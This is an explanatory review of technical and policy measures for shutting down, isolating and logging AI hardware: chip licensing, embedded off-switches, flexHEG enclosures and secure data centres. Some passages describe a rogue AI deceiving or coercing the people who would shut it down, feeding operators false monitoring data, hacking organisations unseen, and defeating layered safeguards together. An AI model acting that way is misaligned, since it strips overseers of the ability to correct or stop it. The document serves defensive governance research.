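# Remote shutdown, air-gapping and activity logging for AI hardware: what has been tested and what has not

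## Remote shutdown, air gaps and activity logs: what they are and what a test must show

Remote shutdown, air-gapping and activity logging are three ways to control the hardware that runs artificial intelligence (AI), or to find out afterwards what that hardware has done. Governments, chip makers and researchers have proposed each of them, for purposes ranging from stopping a runaway AI system to policing a treaty. Some of the technology is already in products that customers use every day, and some has been described but not built.

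An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for training or running AI models, such as the H100 from the US company Nvidia. Several AI chips share a server, a single computer with its own ordinary processor, memory and network ports. Fast cables join servers into a cluster so that many chips can work on one job. A data centre is the building that supplies clusters with power, cooling and a connection to the outside. Training a leading model, which means producing it from data, occupies hundreds or thousands of chips at once, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms. Running a finished model takes far fewer. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than those that could have produced it.

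Remote shutdown means stopping or slowing AI hardware from another location, either by sending a command or by withholding permission. If communication fails, a chip that stops only on command keeps running, while one that needs renewed permission stops.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer system and the outside world. It prevents data and software from leaving over a network and intruders from entering over one. It also blocks remote stop commands, so an operator cannot simply combine an air gap with remote shutdown.

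An activity log is a record of the work that hardware has done, made by the hardware or next to it. It is often based on telemetry, the routine measurements that machines report, such as power draw. Data centres already collect plenty of telemetry, but it is harder for an outsider (the verifier) to know whether to believe a record from the party running the machines (the operator).

Politicians mostly speak of a "kill switch". Congressman Ted Lieu's press release of 23 July, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill's trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model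 takes a risky action that its developer did not intend. Days before Lieu's announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents went rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI startup Hugging Face. By late November, Lieu, newly chosen as chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the bill before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

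California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, asked officials to assess whether a kill switch for frontier models was technically feasible, with an independent body verifying "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works. Newsom released the resulting recommendations in November and promoted the idea, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Importantly, the September order does not specify where in the system the switch would sit.

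### Where a shutdown can act

A shutdown can act at many "intervention levels", as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji put it in *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Each level has an owner with technical control over the switch, who may not be the company that developed the AI. Shutdowns can also vary in scope. An infrastructure owner, for example, might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. Most proposals act at one of four levels.

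The narrowest is the AI agent or session. An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer by itself, and a session is a single run of it. In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* that Nvidia's Sentry platform can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of its crossing a security boundary. Sentry isolates an agent, although the headline calls it a hardware kill switch.

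Remote shutdown can also happen one level up, at the cloud account. Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which routinely suspend accounts or cut customers' allocations. Ansari points out that a customer can move to a provider in a more permissive country, and that cloud providers have no control over chips on the customer's own premises.

A chip-level shutdown stops or slows the processor itself. In Hall's September 2026 Scientific American article, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, described a version in which each data-centre chip must receive a message every minute or the system does not operate. Chip licensing schemes work similarly, usually with longer intervals. The attraction is that the control travels with the chip, even to a country where no cloud provider or court will cooperate.

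Colgan and colleagues put disconnecting a data centre from the grid last on a six-step ladder of responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly. It also may not work. On-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events in which they lost their grid connection, and according to the paper's legal analysis, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough. The fifth step is forced disconnection from the network, in effect an air gap imposed by the authorities, which fails if they miss a single cable route.

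Experts can therefore correctly call a kill switch either trivial or impossible, depending on the level they mean. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that doing the same worldwide is "an almost impossible thing to do". A successful test at one level, in one building, is not evidence that a kill switch would work at the others.

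### Three purposes, three standards

The most dramatic use of these measures is in an emergency where an AI system escapes control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. They want rapid, flexible containment measures, and warn that these may fail if the system gains control over significant resources before anyone notices. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat emergency shutdown separately from planned restrictions on AI development because it needs different tools. Somebody must first find the hardware running the system. They consider the shutdown itself fairly straightforward if the system is confined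 to data centres, but are unsure that any shutdown is technically feasible if it has spread to personal computers.

An emergency response must be fast and complete. Stopping 99 copies out of 100 may achieve little, and Colgan and colleagues note that some agents already seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. However, the hardware's owner may be willing to help.

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In one reported case, a smuggler got 2,400 chips past inspectors in Malaysia and on to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists three things regulators need to establish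 about a chip: its location, its user and its use.

For export enforcement, the speed of a shutdown hardly matters, because a smuggled chip that stops working after a month is still a bad purchase. The mechanism must survive for years in the hands of an owner who wants it to fail, without cutting off honest customers by mistake. CNAS favours research on expiring chip licences for this purpose, but stresses that they do not imply the power to switch chips off at will, which it does not advocate. Such a licence could work well for export enforcement and still be nearly useless in an emergency.

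The remaining purpose is checking an international agreement, for example one that limits the training of very large models. Here the verifier may not need to prevent anything. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, borrows from cryptography the idea of a "covert adversary": a party that would like to cheat, but only if it can stay hidden. Write *p* for the chance of detection, *C* for the cost of getting caught and *G* for the expected gain from cheating. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

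*p* × *C* > *G*.

If exposure would harm a government ten times as much as a violation would benefit it, any chance of detection above one in ten is enough to deter it. Repeated checks make detection more likely. If each random check has only a 5 per cent chance of exposing a violation and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Deterrence also depends on two assumptions that are not engineering matters: that a detected violation can be attributed to the government responsible, and that exposure would really do it serious harm.

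A log used to verify a treaty must give the verifier assurance against evasion while protecting the operator's secrets. Logs used for other purposes mostly don't have to do both. No government would agree to install a log that exposed every violation but also gave away the operator's models. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya's 2026 research note on devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable, starts from these two needs.

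### The building blocks

Most of the designs draw on a small stock of computer-security techniques.

- **Firmware** is the low-level software, stored on a device, that starts it up and controls its basic functions. Anyone who can replace a chip's firmware can change how the chip behaves.
- A **cryptographic signature** is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A chip that loads only firmware with its manufacturer's signature will reject an altered version.
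- A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so an operator can hand over the hash today, keep the file private, and prove later that the file is still the same.
- **Attestation** is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running, which another party can check.
- A **trusted execution environment** is a protected area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The H100 has one.

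These techniques depend on each other. An attestation is reliable only if its signing key stays secret, and that key is inside a machine owned by the party being inspected.

### Who might try to defeat the mechanism

Whether a mechanism is secure depends on who is attacking it, and Ansari separates attackers into three classes. Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties and mostly look for weaknesses in software. Existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle deal with them. Well-resourced non-state groups can also attack selected chips physically, using commercially available equipment. States have specialised semiconductor laboratories and can take individual chips apart, though doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible. Ansari considers supply-chain sabotage, which could affect a whole production run, the greater danger from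 states.

Ansari concludes that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. Against commercial and non-state actors, it should make evasion cost more than compliance. Against states, it should be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, a standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work on nuclear material. Tamper evidence seems a sensible standard for a treaty, where exposure is the penalty, but it works badly in an emergency, where the evidence may turn up after the harm. The economic argument also covers only attacks that someone must repeat chip by chip, not those that exploit a flaw common to every chip of one model.

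The AI system itself can be the adversary. It fits none of these classes, because it does not own the hardware and has no laboratory. Colgan and colleagues describe how it might instead deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, compromise the computers that transmit the order, or feed its operators false monitoring data so that nobody sees a reason to act. In their hypothetical case, an agent running on rented hardware breaks into a few hundred organisations over several weeks while the logs its operator reads show nothing wrong.

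Their most useful point for anyone designing a test is that an adversarial system would try to make all the layers of protection fail together. Engineers often rely on layers because they assume this will not happen. Testing each safeguard alone, while the others are working, would miss this kind of failure.

### Four claims that a test can support

Public discussion tends to conflate four claims about a safeguard: that a design exists, that a prototype works, that the safeguard works at scale, and that it works against someone trying to defeat it.

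A detailed design can still be untested. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published in 2026 by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, specifies the architecture of a device for checking the traffic in and out of a cluster. It gives an encouraging estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, which Tee and Happel presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes a working prototype. The method recognises individual AI chips by their physical differences, so a location check need not depend on a stored key. It re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy "in small-scale tests", which do not show whether that accuracy would hold across a large population of chips.

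Scale matters partly because an error that is rare on any one chip becomes frequent across many. If a licence check wrongly failed one chip in 1,000 each day, a laboratory with eight chips would probably see no fault for months. A data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 100 a day, and since many chips work on a single training job, each loss could interrupt the other chips on that job.

Wide use does not prove the last claim either. Nvidia sells the H100's trusted execution environment commercially, yet CNAS states that it cannot protect against an attacker with physical access to the chip. Evidence for this claim has to come from a real attack or from a red team, a group assigned to defeat the system. The result holds only for the kinds of adversary the attackers could imitate. Readiness ratings, which run from an idea to proven use, are a better guide to the other three claims than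 to this one.

The evidence is therefore easiest to weigh by kind. Published designs come first, and they show only that a design exists. Expert ratings add informed opinion about what engineers could build. Laboratory tests come next, then systems already in service, and finally incidents in which a safeguard faced an unplanned fault or attack.

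## Designs for switching off AI chips remotely

The most detailed published designs for shutting down an AI chip rely on an expiring operating licence instead of a stop signal. The licence is a signed digital file that the chip must hold to run at full speed, and somebody has to renew it when it expires. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in a footnote to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and so could block a stop signal. Petrie (2025) adds in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably signal a chip in an unknown place if its holder has shielded it and kept it off the internet. Blocking a licence doesn't help the owner, because the chip stops without one.

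James Petrie wrote or co-wrote the fullest version of each design below. The designs share many assumptions, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

### Offline licensing

Researchers at CNAS and RAND proposed offline licensing in January 2024, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a minimal version in detail. The chip can check a licence offline, without a network connection. A regulator signs each licence, which is a small file containing an allowance of clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor), the identity number of one chip, and a serial number. The chip then does the following:

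1. When it starts up, it looks in its memory for a licence that it has not used.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature is the regulator's.
3. It permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down.
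5. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it reports an error and does no more computing.

Petrie measures licences in clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time. The paper's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired licence falls back to 1 per cent of its computing performance, much as some commercial processors keep features locked until the customer pays. This is gentler on an honest customer whose licence has lapsed than a full shutdown would be, but a data centre with 100,000 expired chips would still have the combined throughput of 1,000 working ones. That would cripple a large training run, but the data centre might still be able to slowly run a dangerous model that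 had already been trained.

### A firmware version for existing chips

Petrie's 2024 design is delivered as a firmware update. For it to work, the chip must already reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, block a return to older versions, and contain some memory that the owner cannot easily rewrite. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has all three features, but the documentation does not show how much of the protected memory is free.

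The free space limits how many licences the chip can use, because it has to record each one to stop the owner from using it again. Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits may be available. If there were room to record 60 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last a month, and a regulator who refused a renewal might wait a month for the chip to stop. Alternatively, the chip could send out a new request each time it starts, which removes the need to record old licences but makes the system more complicated.

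Manufacturers could load the firmware onto new chips at the factory. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests that governments require the update, or that owners who skip it lose their warranty or favourable treatment in future export applications. Neither approach would persuade a smuggler who already has the chips and does not plan to buy more.

Petrie accepts that physical attacks could defeat the firmware version, but expects them to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Petrie roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months, but had no access to the chips' internal designs when making that estimate.

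### Embedded off-switches

A firmware check gives attackers a single target, and defeating it unlocks the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design therefore spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the chip's ordinary logic. Each block controls a simple but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and the job runs only while the block has an allowance left.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues the licences. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it carries out. At zero it stops carrying out operations, and the chip no longer computes correctly. An old licence cannot be reused, because every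 request contains a new random number. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences the chance of a new number matching an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

Petrie argues that an attacker would have to get past all of the blocks without damaging the logic they control, which reverses the usual advantage of attackers, who need to succeed only once. The main adversary Petrie has in mind is a secret project with perhaps $1 billion, trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more. An open attack by a government would be harder to defend against.

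On Petrie's figures the blocks would take up very little room. The largest part of each is the circuit that checks signatures, at roughly 9,000 logic gates. With four transistors to a gate, that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so for 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

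This assumes that a share of the transistors takes up an equal share of the chip's area, and it leaves out the connections that carry random numbers out of the blocks and licences into them.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attack. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have faced similar attacks for years, and their protective circuits take area, power and design effort. Ansari thinks the proposal ignores these requirements.

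That objection seems to hold only in part. Some of those circuits exist to stop secrets from leaking, and the blocks in Petrie's main design store only a public key, which is not secret. But Petrie also lists protection against deliberately induced faults as a countermeasure, and the 40,000 figure covers little besides the signature check. Petrie also wants to mix in other kinds of block, some of which store secrets, so that one flaw does not compromise them all.

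If full protection made every block ten times larger, the total would rise to 5 per cent of the H100's transistors. That would be unwelcome on an expensive chip but would not obviously rule the design out. Petrie and Aarne (2025) guess in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that added cost becomes a significant burden at 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances and at 5 per cent where a regulation requires it. If cost rose in proportion to area, the larger blocks would be right at the limit for the regulated case.

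### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, put the mechanism for locking an AI chip in a second, much simpler chip beside it. This second chip, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect everything that passes in or out. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the reports that describe the design.

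The guarantee processor's main use is to check claims about the AI chip's work, but it can also shut the chip down. Petrie and colleagues point out that if the processor requires an unexpired licence for any use of the chip, whoever issues the licences effectively has a remote off-switch. A government might instead require a licence only for very large training runs, whereas the 2024 firmware design simply turns a chip on or off.

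The enclosure has its own shutdown mechanism. If its sensors detect tampering, it wipes the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Building the enclosure looks like the hardest part. An AI chip can give off 1,200 watts, and that heat has to escape through a barrier that keeps instruments out. Sealed security processors with the highest rating under the US federal standard are already on sale, but Petrie and Aarne count only four, and AI chips run much hotter. Petrie and Aarne also think governments can probably break into the best existing enclosures, and find the cost per chip hard to estimate.

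Ansari considers one enclosure easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but notes that it creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much passing all the AI chip's traffic through the guarantee processor would reduce performance. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encryption alone would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network, but 11 per cent for traffic between the chip and its memory.

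Separate hardware may also make commercial sense. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a company that wants to tighten security features on the AI chip itself may have to delay or replace the whole chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest modifying the network controller, which connects an AI chip to the rest of its cluster, to do the guarantee processor's job. Technicians could add the modified controller to existing machines, but it might also be easier for an owner to disconnect.

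### When the network fails

Licences can shut down a chip even without a network connection, because they expire, but the shutdown is delayed. The length of a licence determines both how long an honest data centre can keep running without contact with the issuer and how long a chip can run after the issuer decides to cut it off. With 30-day licences, both can be as long as 30 days. If the issuer made the decision at a random moment, the chip would run for another 15 days on average.

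Nitzberg described a shorter licence, renewed by a message every minute. It would stop a chip almost at once, but it would also stop every chip in the building whenever the connection dropped for more than a minute. Petrie and colleagues propose an adjustable interval, and give the example of a compulsory firmware update every three months. A chip would presumably receive a shorter interval only with its next update, so the authorities would have to shorten the interval before an emergency.

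The delay matters mainly in an emergency, when a cooperative owner can switch the chips off faster with an ordinary command or the power switch.

The designs also behave differently after a power cut. Petrie's firmware version can store several licences in advance, so a chip that restarts during a network outage can move on to the next one, though it loses the remainder of the last. This gives owners a reason to stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. The embedded blocks restart at zero and need a fresh exchange with the issuer. If a storm cut both the power and the network, chips with these blocks would come back on but not work until somebody restored contact. Petrie suggests satellite links and hand-carried storage devices as fallbacks.

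*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that licences, unlike stop commands, can cross an air gap on physical media. Petrie and Aarne propose a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so that licences could come in and nothing could leave. The embedded design is less suited to a data diode because its blocks have to send random numbers out. Petrie estimates the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes and concedes that it may worry operators of air-gapped sites. That estimate seems to be based on fewer than 1,000 blocks. If a chip had 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each, it would send 160 kilobytes at every renewal.

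### Is a kill switch itself a vulnerability?

The best-known objection is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025 by Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Nvidia was under pressure from the US and Chinese governments at the time. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* connects the post with the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require tracking technology in AI chips and left open the possibility of remote kill switches. China's internet regulator had also summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*.

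Reber argues that a built-in kill switch is a permanent flaw, outside the user's control, which hackers and hostile states would try to exploit. Good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can bring down a system, and he says a kill switch creates such a weakness. He cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' confidence.

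Much of this does not apply to the licensing designs. NVIDIA mainly attacks secret controls that work without the user's knowledge, whereas Petrie and colleagues would publish the entire flexHEG design for outsiders to inspect. The licensing designs also contain no stop command for a hacker to send. A rule limited to top data-centre chips would not cover the game consoles and casino machines that Reber lists as affected products. Top data-centre chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

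Reber's point about single points of failure still applies, but the single point of failure is now the issuer. Anyone who could stop the issuer from signing licences for long enough would shut down every chip that needs those licences. Petrie requires that nobody be able to exploit the blocks to shut out legitimate users, but has not shown that the design meets this requirement.

### Who holds the keys

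If an attacker destroyed every copy of the issuer's signing keys, the chips would run out of licences and never work again. An attacker who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, which would make the off-switch useless. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, storing keys in specialised hardware, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign licences.

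The embedded design fixes the public key into the circuit during manufacture. This protects the key from tampering but leaves no obvious way to replace it if somebody steals the matching signing key. In the firmware design, the public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer could change it with an update.

Even perfectly safe keys would give their holder power over other countries' computing. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disabling, and expects chip-importing states to resist a system that would be controlled by a few producing countries, mainly the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI treaty body, has no power to switch off a country's reactors remotely.

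Several proposals would therefore divide control. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from a fraction of approved regulators, such as two-thirds. Petrie and colleagues consider requiring all or a majority of a group of governments to sign, and also the opposite arrangement, in which any one signature is enough. These have very different effects. If *k* of *n* governments must sign, then *k* of them can license a chip and *n* − *k* + 1 can stop it by refusing. For a group of five:

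| Signatures required | Governments needed to license a chip | Governments needed to block a licence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five members to sign gives the best protection against a stolen key, but lets any member shut off the chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, no member can cut off another, but any member can license whatever it likes. Under majority rule, the majority could still cut off a country in the minority. Ansari reports that no prototype of such joint control exists and that basic questions remain open, including what happens when a signatory does not respond.

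Petrie and colleagues also suggest permanently guaranteeing a minimum of permitted work, such as computing on small clusters, even if the issuer refuses everything else. This would limit the issuer's power, but the authorities could not reliably close a loophole in the guarantee later. No arrangement of keys can bind a country that makes its own chips, because it can start making them without the lock.

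### What has been built

In April 2026 Ansari classed both hardware off-switches and flexHEG as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Petrie does not report that anyone has built the security blocks, either as a manufactured chip or on a field-programmable gate array, a reconfigurable chip used to test circuit designs. The 2024 firmware proposal is also only a design on paper.

Some flexHEG hardware exists. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, mention an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, without trying to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne had referred to a prototype that measures power use at high resolution. Measuring a chip's power use may help to check what the chip is doing, but it does not show that a guarantee processor can stop the chip when a licence expires.

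Malek's (2026) undergraduate thesis at Princeton, *The AI Kill Switch*, used a simulated graphics processor to find which cuts to its memory system would slow it most effectively. Disabling some of its shared memory banks, fast storage that the processor's cores use in common, worked best. Working in the code that engineers write before a chip is manufactured, Malek then designed and evaluated a circuit that disables these banks while the processor is running. The circuit slows the chip down, but would still need a licence check to control it.

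Chip makers may have tried more shutdown designs than they have published. NVIDIA says its chips contain no kill switches, but that does not rule out laboratory experiments.

A paper design can still be informative. Petrie's shows that the exchange of random numbers and licences makes sense, that engineers have already developed signature circuits of the necessary size, and that thousands of blocks would plausibly fit on a chip. It cannot show how often they would stop a chip by mistake, and here the large number of blocks is a disadvantage. Suppose each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, and a single failure were enough to spoil the chip's work. With 10,000 blocks, the chance of at least one failure would be

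1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 per cent.

A data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 of them a year to faults in their locks. Petrie expects the methods that chip makers already use for other circuits to keep such faults under control. That may be right, but only measurements on working hardware can establish the real failure rate.

A design on paper is an even poorer guide to how well a mechanism would resist attack. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on a workshop that included hardware security researchers, list tamper protection among the unsolved problems. In an interview for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, one hardware security expert said that whenever the security community had been able to examine a chip's dedicated security region, it had broken the region's guarantees.

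## Designs for cutting a data centre off from outside networks

An operator can isolate a data centre at the edge of the site, without putting a lock in every chip. Most designs for isolated AI data centres are meant to stop spies from stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a copy. The usual standard is the five security levels that RAND (2024) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A system at Level 5, the highest, could plausibly withstand most top-priority operations by the world's most capable state hackers.

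Isolation could also contain a rogue AI system, but designers have worked less on that use. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect defences against spies to overlap substantially with defences against a misaligned AI, but they leave measures aimed specifically at the AI to later versions. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

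### Degrees of isolation

A data centre with no network connection still exchanges a lot with the outside world. Staff carry software and data in, and results out, on disks. Technicians bring tools and spare parts, and they may come often, because hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Some of the parts may arrive with hidden flaws. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage purchases of components from China.

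Thiergart and colleagues would put interlocking double doors at every entrance to the protected area, keep at least two authorised people present at all times, and give everyone else an escort. In 2024 RAND proposed a stricter maintenance rule. Staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to diagnose a critical fault, so operators would have to accept longer breakdowns. A machine's electricity use varies with its work, so somebody monitoring the power line outside might learn about that work. The task force's draft therefore requires equipment that conditions the power before it reaches the machines.

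A data diode, the one-way link that Petrie and Aarne suggest for delivering licences, is the next step up in connectivity. If it points inwards, it can bring in updates but cannot send anything back, not even confirmation that a file arrived intact. It also does not protect against malicious files. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area and screening it first, but they concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. If the diode points outwards, it can send logs to an inspector without giving intruders a way in, but secrets could still leave with the logs.

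A site that answers customers' questions needs traffic in both directions, so its operator might keep a few connections and monitor them all. The task force's draft adds a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The weights of a leading model run to terabytes while most answers are short, so the limit can let answers through and still make copying the weights impractically slow. It works even if nobody notices the theft. It depends on the model being much larger than everything that legitimately leaves, and Thiergart and colleagues say that an operator needs other controls when it isn't. Some of the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report thought rate limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

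Designers also use the term "air-gapped" loosely. In the task force's draft, the main network has no outside connections but can span several buildings joined by encrypted links. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the most valuable models. The draft calls these air-gapped too, although code enters and answers leave through rate-limited connections. Readers therefore need a list of the remaining connections to judge how isolated an "air-gapped" site is.

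The links between buildings may be the weakest part. Thiergart and colleagues want two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic. They are unsure whether even this would keep out a state. If it would not, operators would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted disks, which might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. That would be a loss for companies such as Microsoft, which, according to Guo and Tomlinson, connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre so that they can train a model together in near real time.

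### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is a design for Level 5 sites that run finished models (inference) but do not train them. It combines data diodes with partitioning and formal methods. Partitioning divides the site's systems into separate zones, so that an intruder in one zone does not automatically reach the others. RAND would apply formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component's design meets its specification, to the protocols that carry data between zones. RAND also wants engineers to include as few features as possible, because each additional feature is something else to secure and verify.

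An inference site must take in questions and send out answers. Diodes can keep the two flows apart, but they cannot detect whether an answer contains information that should have stayed inside. The protocols would presumably have to do that, which would make them the most important part to get right.

RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Comer and Young make similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March 2026; Steve Comer also works at RAND. They started from the losses that a site must prevent, then cut every unnecessary step and feature. Their design is a custom-built site with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and few people, for a service that can tolerate delays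 and interruptions. They think that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". Such a custom-built site could process a batch of documents overnight, but it could not run an agent that needs to browse the web.

RAND states that its sites "can be implemented today using proven technologies". This is fairly convincing for the individual technologies. Partitioned networks are routine in high-security organisations, and the standard US government catalogue of security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues quote, already mentions hardware that enforces one-way flows. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) cite two formal-methods projects, seL4 and mC2, whose engineers proved that small but critical pieces of system software were free of several kinds of error. The paper adds that such software is notoriously labour-intensive to write.

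The evidence for the whole site is much thinner. A proof about seL4 does not cover a new protocol for moving AI queries between zones, so engineers would have to prove that separately. Proofs also hold only if the hardware behaves as described, and they do not cover tampered parts or bribed technicians. Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial AI chips still fall short of Level 5 because Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's ordinary processor to isolate their memory, and chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. Keeping people out of the building would help with physical attacks but would not change how the chips work.

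RAND recommends that interested organisations start detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that nobody has built such a site yet. Its statement is best read as a claim that no new science is needed. By the earlier criteria for judging safeguards, a design exists and similar parts work elsewhere, but nobody has prototyped the whole site or had a red team attack it.

Two years earlier, RAND had written that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the 2024 report assumed that customers need constant online access to models, and the 2026 design gives up most of that service. The 2024 report called for more research into protecting models that are offered this way. RAND's confidence in the 2026 design therefore does not extend to a large commercial data centre, still less to one that trains new models. The goal itself is also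 disputed, since some of the experts interviewed in 2024 thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Guillotine

Mickens and colleagues treat the AI model as the attacker in their design for Guillotine, a hypervisor (software that runs other programs in a confined space and controls their access to the machine). Ordinary hypervisors share a processor with the programs they confine, and this sharing can leak information about the hypervisor. Guillotine would run on special processors with separate cores (independent computing units) and separate memory for the model and the hypervisor. Every request from the model's cores to a network, a disk or even an AI chip would go through the hypervisor.

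The design has six increasingly severe levels of isolation. The first is normal supervised operation, and the second adds tighter restrictions and extra logging. At the third, the model loses all input and output, but the power stays on so that people can examine the model. The fourth cuts power and physically disconnects the cables. The fifth damages the cables so that somebody must replace them, and the sixth destroys the equipment, for instance by flooding the building.

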